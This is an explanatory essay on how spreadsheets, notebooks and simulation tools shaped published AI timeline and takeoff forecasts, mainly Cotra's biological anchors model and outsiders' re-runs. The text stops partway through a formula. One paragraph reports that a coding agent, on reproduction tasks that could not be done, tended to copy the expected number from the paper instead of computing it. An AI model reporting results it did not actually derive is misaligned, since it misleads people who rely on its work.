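# How the choice of modeling tool shaped published AI timeline and takeoff models

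## What these models calculate and how a tool can shape them

An AI timelines model calculates a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. An AI takeoff model calculates how fast AI capability, or its effect on the economy, grows between two stated milestones. Since 2020, researchers have released several influential forecasts of these kinds as working files that readers can open and often run. These include a notebook with spreadsheets attached, a simulation run through a website, an economic model solved numerically, and a short Python script. The choice of tool may have affected what the forecasters put into their models and how easily others could find mistakes.

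Two models with different milestones can give different dates without contradicting each other. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimates when an AI system will arrive whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

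### From a question to a distribution

Modelers can't directly calculate when AI will reach a given capability, so they first pick something measurable to stand in for it, usually computation. They measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding two numbers. Training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a guide to Cotra's report in 2022. The guide explains that Cotra split the question in two, asking how much computation it would take to train such a system and in which year a developer could afford that much.

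The training requirement is the amount of computation that the modeler assumes is enough to train the AI being forecast. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴. To account for better software, they use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the software's efficiency. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with software four times as efficient as the baseline counts as 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

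A toy model with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit. Let C be the effective compute of the largest run that anyone can afford today, R the training requirement, and g the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude per year. The wait in years is then

T = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / g

With C at 10²⁶, R at 10³⁰ and g at 1, the gap is four orders of magnitude and the wait is four years.

Nobody knows R or g. Suppose R is equally likely to be 10²⁸ or 10³², and g is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. The four combinations give an output distribution with waits of 2, 4, 6 and 12 years, each with a probability of 25%, so the chance of arrival within five years is 50%. Real models have more inputs, most of them with a continuous range, so nobody can list all the combinations. A Monte Carlo run instead draws a value for each input at random from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats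 this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 draws put the arrival before 2035, the model's probability of arrival before 2035 is 30%.

The toy calculation assumes that R and g are independent, but they may be related. If AI is simply a hard problem, the requirement may be large and software progress slow for the same reason. In the extreme case, the high value of R always occurs with the low value of g, and only the 2-year and 12-year waits remain, each with a 50% chance. The chance of a 12-year wait has then doubled, although neither input's own distribution has changed. An author who draws every input separately is assuming independence, knowingly or not.

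So far g has been constant, but in most takeoff models it changes because AI helps with AI research. This is a feedback loop, in which an output (here AI capability) raises its own later growth. Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report was that full automation of cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, or four orders of magnitude. At a steady one order of magnitude a year, crossing that gap takes four years. If each order of magnitude gained makes growth 50% faster, it takes 1 + 0.67 + 0.44 + 0.30, or about 2.4 years. When several such loops interact, there is usually no neat formula for the answer, so modelers have to compute it step by step, and the choice of tool begins to matter.

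### Five media and what they cost

Spreadsheets became known for making recalculation fast. Levy (1984), in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, described a Cincinnati accountant who once needed twenty hours to answer a client's question about a different interest rate. With a spreadsheet, it took fifteen minutes. A forecaster can likewise change the growth rate in one cell, and every date that depends on it updates. The intermediate numbers are visible too, but *Computational Models of Spreadsheet Development* (2008) points out that the screen shows the formula only for the selected cell, so a reader has to select cells one at a time to see how the numbers are connected.

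Feedback loops are awkward to build in a spreadsheet, some much more than others. If this year's capability depends on last year's, the author gives each year a column and points each formula one column to the left. It is harder when two quantities in the same year depend on each other. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, give an example from company valuation, where a firm's value depends on its cost of capital and the cost of capital depends on the firm's value. A modeler who guesses a value of $60 million and gets $80 million back has to enter the $80 million and repeat until the guess and the result agree. Excel can do this automatically, but Bartholomew and Phillips (2026), in *Excel*, warn that switching this setting on makes circular references harder to find and that errors can go unnoticed.

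Random sampling poses a different problem for a spreadsheet grid. A calculation with ten quantities over eighty years fills 800 cells, so 10,000 separate copies of it would fill eight million. *Identification of Logical Errors through Monte-Carlo Simulation* (2010) states that Excel alone could not run such simulations and that modelers relied on add-in programs. Jafry, Sidoroff and Chi (2008), who were selling an alternative to Excel, reported in *A Computational Framework for the Near Elimination of Spreadsheet Risk* that their system typically ran one large property simulation hundreds of times faster than Excel did. They also complained that Excel gave no control over the seed, the starting number that makes a sequence of random draws repeatable, though that complaint is now old.

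Spreadsheets have improved a lot since then. Excel now has named functions, formulas that fill a whole block of cells, and recursion (functions that call themselves). According to Bartholomew and Phillips, these features cut one loan model from about 200,000 formulas to 158. *Excel as a Turing-complete Functional Programming Environment* (2023) accepts that recursion may let Excel reproduce the results of any other program, but adds that this does not make recursion easy for the typical user. In all five media, if a tool shapes a forecast, it probably does so by making some features harder to build, so that an author with a deadline leaves out a loop that would have taken a week.

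A notebook is a document that mixes text, runnable code and the code's output, and Google Colab runs one in a browser with nothing to install. Scientists like notebooks for quick exploration because they can change one block of code, called a cell, and see the result beneath it. Loops and random draws are as easy to write as in any other program. However, users can run the cells in any order. They can also run a cell that defines a variable, delete the cell, and keep using the variable, a problem *Plainbook* (2026) calls "hidden state". A chart can therefore stay on the page after the code that produced it has changed, and *FlowBook* (2026) notes that standard notebooks don't warn users about this.

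Pimentel and colleagues examined more than 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) reports that only 25% of the valid ones ran without errors, and 5% gave results identical to those saved in the file. Part of the gap between those two figures may be harmless, since a Monte Carlo run without a fixed seed gives slightly different numbers every time.

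A time-stepping program stores the model's current state, applies its rules, moves the clock forward and repeats. Adding feedback takes one line of code, and a Monte Carlo run takes one more outer loop. The drawback is that readers see only the numbers the program prints and need programming skill to extract anything else. Jafry and colleagues saw this in banks, where once a developer had rewritten an analyst's spreadsheet in another language, the model became a "black box" that the analyst could no longer change.

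The length of the time step can also distort a model's results. William Nordhaus's DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate, originally used ten-year steps. Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, found that Nordhaus's adjustment for the long step gave capital an effective life of about 15 years instead of the stated 10. Fiddaman's remedy was a shorter step.

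DICE also uses a numerical optimizer, a program that searches for the choices that maximize a stated goal. In DICE, the choices are how much to save and how far to cut emissions in each period, and the goal is total human welfare, with later welfare counting for less. The solver finds the best path, so the modeler does not have to specify how investors behave. But it chooses for all periods together, so early choices depend on later events. Fiddaman observed that DICE's investment in 1965 already adjusts to climate damage late in the 21st century.

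The goal can also make some feedback loops hard to add. When Fiddaman let wealth influence population growth, the solver began to produce solutions with a larger and poorer population, because the welfare formula rates ten billion people on $5,000 a year above five billion on $10,000. This ranking had caused no problem while population was a fixed input.

A playground is a web page on which readers change a model's inputs and see the results without touching the code. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* announced one for the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI had coded on Davidson's behalf. A playground is the easiest way for readers to try a model, but the author has to build it and update it whenever the model changes. Readers can also change only the inputs on the page, not the model's structure, unless the code is public too. Jafry and colleagues recommended much the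 same arrangement to banks as a safety measure. Staff would send inputs through a browser and never open the spreadsheet, which would prevent them from breaking it but also from inspecting it.

### Which came first, the tool or the structure

Levy quoted Marshall McLuhan: "We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us." He worried that people with spreadsheets focus on what they can enter in a cell. One restaurant owner ran fifteen scenarios and found that a money market fund would pay nearly as well as the business. The owner kept the restaurant out of love for the work, which the model did not include.

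The causation can just as well run the other way. A forecaster who already believes that feedback loops dominate the future will choose a program that handles them, and one who wants to combine a few distributions will choose a spreadsheet or a notebook. Either direction would produce the same match between tool and structure, so the match alone doesn't show that the tool shaped the model. Authors also choose tools for reasons unrelated to structure. For example, Welch is helping Nordhaus distribute the 2023 version of the DICE model in Python because, as Welch explains in *DICE*, Python is open source and far more researchers know it.

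A statement like Welch's is the most direct evidence, but authors seldom explain such choices and may not notice options that their software doesn't suggest. The published files can provide some of the missing evidence. A timeline that stops at the last column, a loop unrolled into a fixed number of passes, or a single number where the neighboring inputs have distributions may be there because the tool made the alternative difficult, or may be a simplification that the author would have made with any tool.

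Rebuilding the same logic in another tool is a stronger test. *DICEModel.jl* reimplements DICE in the language Julia, exactly matching the original's structure, data and output, and extends it to several regions. The equations evidently did not depend on the software Nordhaus used. Fiddaman rebuilt DICE in a simulation package and replaced the optimized savings rate with a rule of thumb that uses no knowledge of the future. The best carbon tax for 2005 stayed at $9 per ton of carbon, and the tax for 2105 fell from $25 to $22. When Fiddaman instead stopped discounting the welfare of later generations, with a matching change in the weight on inequality, the 2005 tax rose from $8 to $44 (the baseline shifts slightly with the time step). For the carbon tax, at least, an ethical assumption mattered far more than perfect foresight about savings.

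Perfectly rebuilding a model in a second tool shows that the tool can represent the model's structure, but it gives little evidence of whether the author would have thought of that structure while using that tool. Tools and habits of thought tend to come together. Fiddaman's other changes, such as the link from wealth to population, came from a school of modeling that grew up around simulation software.

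### What an audit involves

An audit is an outsider's check of a model. It consists of reading the model, re-running it, changing its inputs, and comparing the code with the write-up. These tasks require different skills, and a tool that makes one easy may make another hard.

A traditional audit of a moderately sized business spreadsheet, with 500 to 1,500 distinct formulas, took 25 to 75 hours, according to a 2001 estimate by PricewaterhouseCoopers researchers that *Breaking Out of the Cell* (2008) cites. Spreadsheets probably deserve at least as much scrutiny as code. *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) reports that the two start out with similar error rates, but that spreadsheets in use end up with more errors because the people who build them skip the checks that programmers routinely make.

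Re-running published code now takes much less work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI coding agents on the original data and code from 54 published studies. Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right and Codex 62.1%, using models that are no longer the newest. The test excluded studies whose code did not work, so the rates would be lower on unscreened files. Ten of the tasks were impossible to reproduce because something was missing, and both agents recognized this every time. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's score on those ten fell to 63.3%, apparently because it tended to take the expected number from the text. A human auditor who knows the expected answer may be tempted to do the same.

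Changing the inputs shows which assumptions most affect the result. In the toy model above, halving g doubles every wait, while a tenfold error in R adds only a year or two. Playgrounds are built for this, and a separate settings file, such as the one in Welch's version of DICE, works nearly as well. People do this less than they think they should. *Identification of Logical Errors through Monte-Carlo Simulation* cites a 1990s survey of Australian spreadsheet developers in which 63% agreed that they should test values beyond the normal range and 33% said they did.

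The remaining check is to compare the code with the paper's text. *SciCoQA* (2026) sorts mismatches between the two into three types: the code does something different from what the paper describes, includes an important component that the paper omits, or lacks a step that the paper describes. Some mismatches arise because different people wrote the paper and the program, and others because nobody updated the manuscript after a late change to the code. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) stresses that a successful re-run does not rule out any of these mismatches. For example, if the write-up of the toy model said that growth slows after 2030 but the script kept g constant, re-running the script would still reproduce the published chart exactly.

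## The biological anchors model: a notebook and its spreadsheets

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared the draft as four long Google documents with a Python notebook and several spreadsheets. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, she defined "transformative" as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

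Cotra told Filan that TAI could arrive before such training is affordable if several specialized systems together had the same effect. She said it could also arrive later if developers lacked suitable data or training environments.

### How much computation training would take

Most of the work went into the training requirement, given the algorithms of 2020. For four of the six anchors, Cotra calculated it with one formula:

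Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the AI performs per subjective second, which is the time the AI takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points the AI must learn from. The exponent α has a median of about 0.8, so an AI with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.

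Cotra based F on the human brain. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. Cotra explained to Filan that a transformative AI might need somewhat less than the brain's full range of abilities, lowering the estimate by about one order of magnitude, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's. This gave F a median of 10¹⁶.

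Cotra derived P by shifting the whole distribution for F down by a factor of about 30, which gives a median of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She did this because existing neural networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters. A high value of F therefore always comes with a high value of P, and a tenfold increase in F raises the training requirement by nearly two orders of magnitude.

The effective horizon, H, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback after every word, but a program learning the game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it won. In the extreme case, which resembles evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which takes years to learn. Cotra thought every value from one second to several years was plausible. A side spreadsheet assumes that a fraction q of the training data has the shortest horizon,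 a fraction q of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years.

The report applies the formula to a smaller problem, an AI that learns new video games as fast as people do. It would have 3 × 10⁹ parameters and perform 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, with a horizon of one hour and K at 1,700. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $200 million in 2020. The formula as Cotra printed it mistakenly uses 10¹¹ in place of P, which would give almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the stated answer is correct for P = 3 × 10⁹. A spreadsheet computes the result from the formula, so the two can't disagree like this, but in a text document a reader has to redo the arithmetic to notice the error.

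### Six anchors and their weights

The six anchors are competing views of which biological quantity is the best guide to the training requirement.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network on the scale of the brain, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
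| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network on the scale of the brain, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network on the scale of the brain, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
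| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of computation and don't use the formula. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more data than a child does, and called the choice of factor somewhat arbitrary. For evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

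Some of these distributions gave a real chance that training TAI would take no more computation than developers had already used. Cotra thought that if that much were enough, some company would already have trained TAI. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP by an amount that shrank as the values rose. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, moving its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution.

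This loss was not visible in the plots because the plotting software automatically rescaled each curve to a total area of one. The lifetime curve became narrower and taller, as if the evidence had made the anchor more precise and no less likely. Cotra warned readers about this and said the weights accounted for the loss. But she set the weights by judgment, and in explaining the lifetime anchor's 5% weight she cited a reduction by "almost a factor of ~2", whereas a loss of 30% would justify a factor of about 1.4. A notebook could easily have applied the exact loss to the weights.

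The same software affected the last row of the table, but only in how the chart displays it. Cotra had no estimate of how much computation TAI would need if every anchor was too low. Without something to fill that 10%, the software would have stretched the other curves to 100%, so she added a "dummy distribution" at an arbitrary place on the chart, which she called "purely a visual aid". The calculation of dates does not use it and assumes that TAI does not arrive this century if every anchor is too low.

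Cotra worked out the weights partly from the top down. She put a 90% chance on the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less being enough, and an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She gave 35% in total to the three anchors that require the least compute and 30% to the medium horizon, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. In conversation with Filan, she called the weighting "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Epoch AI's guide mistakenly swaps two of the report's weights, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

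The weighted mixture of these curves is the distribution for the 2020 training requirement. Cotra told Filan that it "spans about 22 orders of magnitude".

### From the requirement to a year

The rest of the model compares this requirement with what a developer can pay for, using yearly trends in hardware prices, spending and software. The best-guess settings start in 2025, when one dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the most expensive training run costs $1 billion. The price of computation then halves every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years. Affordable computation in year t is

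A(t) = 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5) × 10⁹ × 2^((t − 2025)/2)

Both trends have ceilings. A dollar never buys more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and spending on one run stays below 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year. According to Epoch AI, Cotra based the spending limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Better software lowers the requirement. The main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers in image recognition were working directly on efficiency. If h is the halving time for anchor i, the requirement in year t is

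Rᵢ(t) = Rᵢ(2020) / 2^((t − 2020)/h)

The probability that TAI is affordable in year t is then the weighted sum

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[Rᵢ(t) ≤ A(t)]

In 2036, a dollar buys 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 21 times as much computation as in 2025. The largest run costs $45 billion, 45 times as much as in 2025. Multiplying that cost by the FLOP per dollar gives 3.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the run.

The probability that each anchor's requirement falls below this amount depends on the spread of its distribution as well as its median. To calculate it by hand, we can assume that each anchor's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. This simplifies Cotra's curves, which differ in width and are sometimes lopsided.

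| Anchor | Software halving time | Median requirement in 2036 (FLOP) | Weight × chance that it is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5% × 93% = 4.7% |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 20% × 54% = 10.7% |
| Genome | 3 years | 7 × 10³¹ | 10% × 13% = 1.3% |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.2 × 10³² | 30% × 11% = 3.2% |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 × 10³⁵ | 15% × 0.1% = 0.0% |
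| Evolution | 2 years | 4 × 10³⁸ | 10% × 0% = 0.0% |

The total is about 20%, close to the full model's 18%. Wider curves, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, would raise the total to 23%. If software progress started in 2025, like the other trends, the total would drop to 16%. The full model also slows each trend as it nears its ceiling. This matters for the short-horizon anchor because Cotra capped its total software improvement at about 100-fold, and the simple trend reaches 40-fold by 2036.

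More than half of the total comes from the short-horizon anchor. With the weights Epoch AI printed, the total would be almost three percentage points lower. Cotra told Filan that she had first given all the anchors equal weight as a check, and that the median barely changed but the probabilities for the next five or ten years were quite different. In the hand calculation, putting 15% on each anchor raises the 2036 figure from 20% to about 26%, which is consistent with her account.

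Cotra published three sets of outputs. The best-guess settings gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, as Epoch AI explains. The aggressive settings gave about 2040, and the conservative ones about 2080 or 2090 (summaries of the draft differ). *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of TAI by 2036 as 18% under the best-guess settings, 45% under the aggressive ones and 2% under the conservative ones. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests treating the aggressive and conservative medians as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median. The date of arrival is far more uncertain, and even the best-guess run gave a 22% chance that TAI would not be affordable by 2100.

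Cotra did not treat the output as a final forecast because she thought it overstated the chance of TAI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and understated it later, when researchers would have had time to find more efficient methods. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with predicting the AI boom but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

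### Which file did what

The biological anchors model combines a Python notebook and a spreadsheet. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), calls it "a quantitative model written in Python", while early readers often called it a spreadsheet. Cotra's report lists a notebook for the 2020 training requirement and a template spreadsheet, *When required computation may be affordable*, for the dates. The notebook produced the anchors' distributions, and the spreadsheet imported them into one of its tabs and applied the trends and the weights. Three filled-in copies of the template hold the best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts.

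This division suited both tools. The notebook multiplied the uncertain quantities, and the spreadsheet handled the affordability calculation, which needs only one number per trend per year. The template also let people who couldn't program enter their own views. Its blank version gives all six anchors equal weight and the same two-year halving time, and assigns no probability to "none of these". A reader who changed only the weights would therefore still be using several assumptions that Cotra rejected.

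The drawback was that a change in one part did not update the rest of the model. A reader who doubted the estimate of the brain's computing power had to change it in the notebook, then import the new distributions into the spreadsheet. As a shortcut, the spreadsheet had only a row for shifting each anchor's imported distribution up or down by a chosen number of orders of magnitude.

A version of the notebook built with the research organization Ought closed this gap. Ought ran Elicit, a forecasting platform where people could enter and share probability distributions. According to Cotra's announcement, the integration let readers see other people's forecasts for various inputs. In Google Colab, readers could enter their own distributions for the computation that a transformative AI runs on, the number of data points it needs, and how likely each anchor is. The notebook then calculated their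 probability of transformative AI by each year. It displayed their entries beside those of Cotra, Tom Davidson and OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, with the forecasters' notes explaining their choices.

This was close to a playground, with the code still visible. It also let two readers who forecast different dates find the input they disagreed on, which they couldn't do from a single published median. But Elicit collected opinions only about quantities already in the model. Someone who thought early AI systems would speed up research could enter that view only indirectly, as a faster trend.

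Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism was about the weights, with some people confident in the lifetime anchor and others doubtful of any anchor that required less compute than evolution. She attributed this to the weights being very subjective and making a big difference, and the hand calculation supports her claim that they make a big difference. The format may also have encouraged the focus on weights, since they were among the easiest things to change.

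### Separate inputs and fixed trends

Cotra linked some of her inputs. In the notebook, F and P move together. The spreadsheet also links the training requirement to software progress, because each anchor has its own halving time and limit. Cotra assumed that more demanding anchors left more room for improvement, up to about 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor compared with 100-fold for the lifetime anchor. This is the opposite of assuming that hard problems come with slow software progress, and it makes very late dates less likely.

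Each trend is a single number. In the best-guess spreadsheet, hardware prices halve every 2.5 years in every possible future, and faster hardware progress never changes what developers are willing to spend. Cotra changed many of these inputs together in the aggressive and conservative copies rather than drawing them at random. This produced three separate answers with no probabilities attached, so nobody could combine them into one distribution.

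The model mostly uses distributions in the notebook and single numbers in the spreadsheets, as one would expect if the choice of tool mattered. But using single numbers for these inputs is a reasonable simplification in any tool. Changing the doubling time for spending from two years to three reduces affordable computation in 2036 by a factor of 3.6, or about half an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the 22 orders of magnitude that the computation requirement spans.

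### Why AI progress does not feed back

The calculation runs once from inputs to answer. It sets out the paths of hardware prices, spending, GDP and software to 2100, then finds when affordable computation exceeds the requirement. AI has no effect on any of these paths. If a system just short of transformative appears in 2035, software progress and developers' budgets in 2036 are the same as they would have been without it. Davidson's later model for Open Philanthropy simulates these effects.

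Cotra recognized that weaker AI could be useful. The report estimates that neural networks trained with short horizons could speed up or automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, and describes programs that already helped a little with routine coding. Leaving AI assistance out of the model changes the numbers somewhat. If it doubled the speed of software progress from 2030 onward, with Cotra's limits on total improvement still in place, the hand calculation for 2036 would give 24% instead of 20%. A larger speedup would raise the figure further, but the limits on software would constrain the increase unless the modeler raised them too.

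The tools may explain why the model leaves out feedback from AI systems to research. Without that feedback, the same path of affordable computation applies to every possible requirement, so the spreadsheet can compare one row of yearly values with the imported distributions. Adding feedback would give each requirement its own path. If TAI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the AI systems of 2030 are nearly transformative and should already be speeding up research, but if it takes 10⁴⁰, they are nowhere near. Thousands of draws would need thousands of paths, which is a bad fit for a spreadsheet.

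It would have been a routine loop in Python, though, and the Elicit notebook already calculated a date. Another omission counts against blaming the spreadsheet. Cotra wrote that researchers would probably learn to train AI with shorter horizons over time, and that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable in later years. The spreadsheet already had separate 2025 and 2100 values for the probability that every anchor was too low. Doing the same for the anchors' weights would have taken a few more cells, but she left it out.

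Cotra's question explains the model's structure better than her software does. She asked when training would become affordable, which requires estimating two quantities and finding where they cross. This structure was also much older than her software. She told Filan that since the 1990s writers such as Ray Kurzweil had compared the computing power of the brain with the falling price of computers, and had predicted human-level AI for some time between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they had left out the computation needed to find the right program, even for someone who already owned a powerful enough computer. Her anchors estimate that computation, which makes the requirement far larger and more uncertain, but she still compares it with a price trend, as the earlier writers did.

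According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Cotra said that she had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on hardware prices, software and spending. Feedback would have belonged in the part that got less attention. According to the announcement, her main focus was "the high-level structure of the framework", and many inputs were still in flux.

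Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether TAI was plausible within 10 to 20 years, and Cotra told Filan that "we are mostly focused on nailing the left tail", meaning the chance of an early arrival. She gave this as a reason for not working out how long a very large training run would take, since that would mostly affect late dates. The same focus would have been a reason to include feedback, which makes early dates more likely. Limited time and an inherited structure explain its absence better than a deliberate judgment that it didn't matter. The split between notebook and spreadsheet at most made feedback easier to leave out.

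## How outsiders re-ran, reviewed and rebuilt biological anchors

Because Cotra published her notebook and spreadsheets, other forecasters could replace her inputs and get a new date. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed both files in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute filled in the template spreadsheet with predictions from its own tournament. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, recalls changing each input in the spreadsheet to what he thought was right.

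### New inputs and new dates

| Forecaster | Training requirement halves every | Price of computation halves every | Other changes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, best guess | 2–3.5 years | 2.5 years | | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 1.3–1.6 years | 2.8 years | AI needs 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second, not 10¹⁶; new weights | 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 1–1.3 years | 2.5 years | AI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second; short horizon gets 40% | 2032 |
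| Tournament superforecasters | 1.6 years | 4.1 years | Largest run costs $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years | about 2090 |
| Kokotajlo | | | Much lower training requirement | about 2030 |

In his best guess, Hobbhahn cut the weights on the genome and evolution anchors from 10% each to 1% and 3%, and moved most of that weight to the lifetime, short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. His change to the brain estimate probably mattered more. Lowering that estimate by 1.5 orders of magnitude lowers the training requirement by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, because the number of parameters falls with it.

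The earlier hand calculation, which treats each anchor as a bell curve, shows the effect of each of Hobbhahn's changes. It gave a 20% chance that TAI is affordable by 2036 under Cotra's settings. Changing only the brain estimate raises this to 44%. Changing only the weights gives 26%, as does changing only the software trend. All of his changes together give about 56%, close to the 50% his median implies.

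The most important change was to an input in the notebook. Hobbhahn edited the code and warned that he might have done it incorrectly.

The tournament re-run used only the spreadsheet and left the training requirement unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) used the median answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each relevant question. With these inputs, the chance that TAI would be affordable by 2050 was 20%, compared with 46% under Cotra's. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative ones a median after 2100.

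Most of the gap came from spending. The tournament's figures imply that the largest training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million. Cotra's imply that spending will by then be close to its limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or roughly $500 billion. The two differ by more than three orders of magnitude, while the forecasts for the price of computation differ by less than one order of magnitude if both start from Cotra's 2020 price.

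None of the tournament questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the forecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra thought that big companies pay two to three times less. The software question covered only image classification up to 2030, but the re-run extended the answer to 2100. Hadshar notes that by 2023 a training run had already cost more than the superforecasters had forecast for 2024.

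The same superforecasters' inputs had a similar effect on Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a separate AI timelines model that estimates the training requirement differently. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that they moved the median from 2036 to 2065. Epoch AI entered ranges where Cotra's spreadsheet has single numbers. For annual growth in spending, Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. The comparison includes a warning that the results change when the model is rerun, a small drawback of random sampling that Cotra's spreadsheet avoids.

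Kokotajlo has given two slightly different accounts of his result. In the discussion of the tournament re-run, he wrote that changing only the training requirement, to a value he found reasonable, would give a median of about 2030. He later recalled adjusting every input. The first account is arithmetically possible, but with Cotra's trends, the hand calculation gives a 50% chance by 2030 only if the median 2020 training requirement is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a million times less than the middle of her distribution.

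### What reviewers found by reading

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argued that the price of computation had recently halved every three to four years, so Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years for the next half-century was too optimistic. He also objected that Cotra used a single number for each trend, which left her uncertainty about the trends out of the final distribution. Both objections required knowing the values in the spreadsheet but not running it. Barnett concluded that the true distribution was later and wider than Cotra's, but he did not calculate a new median.

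One reader replied that a wider distribution also makes early dates more likely, and hoped someone would add uncertainty about the trends to the spreadsheet. If affordable computation has an independent error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the hand-calculated probability for 2036 rises only from 20% to 21%, because the training requirement is already so uncertain. The effect would be larger later in the century, when an error in the growth rate has had longer to compound.

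Another reader raised a problem that changing the inputs to Cotra's model could not fix, because the model has no input for the investment needed to keep the price of computation falling. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25 years. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080.

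Barnett's critique led to a small public correction. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had made a claim about the report that Barnett called misleading, because the report's high probability of TAI this century depended on decades of fast progress. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky answered that he had meant only that the report tried many approaches, and he accepted that his wording had not made this clear.

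David Roodman, an economist, questioned the probability logic. He reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022) later made his summary public. Cotra combined the anchors by averaging their distributions. Roodman thought that in principle they were uncertain measurements of the same quantity, in which case one should multiply them:

Averaging: p(x) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

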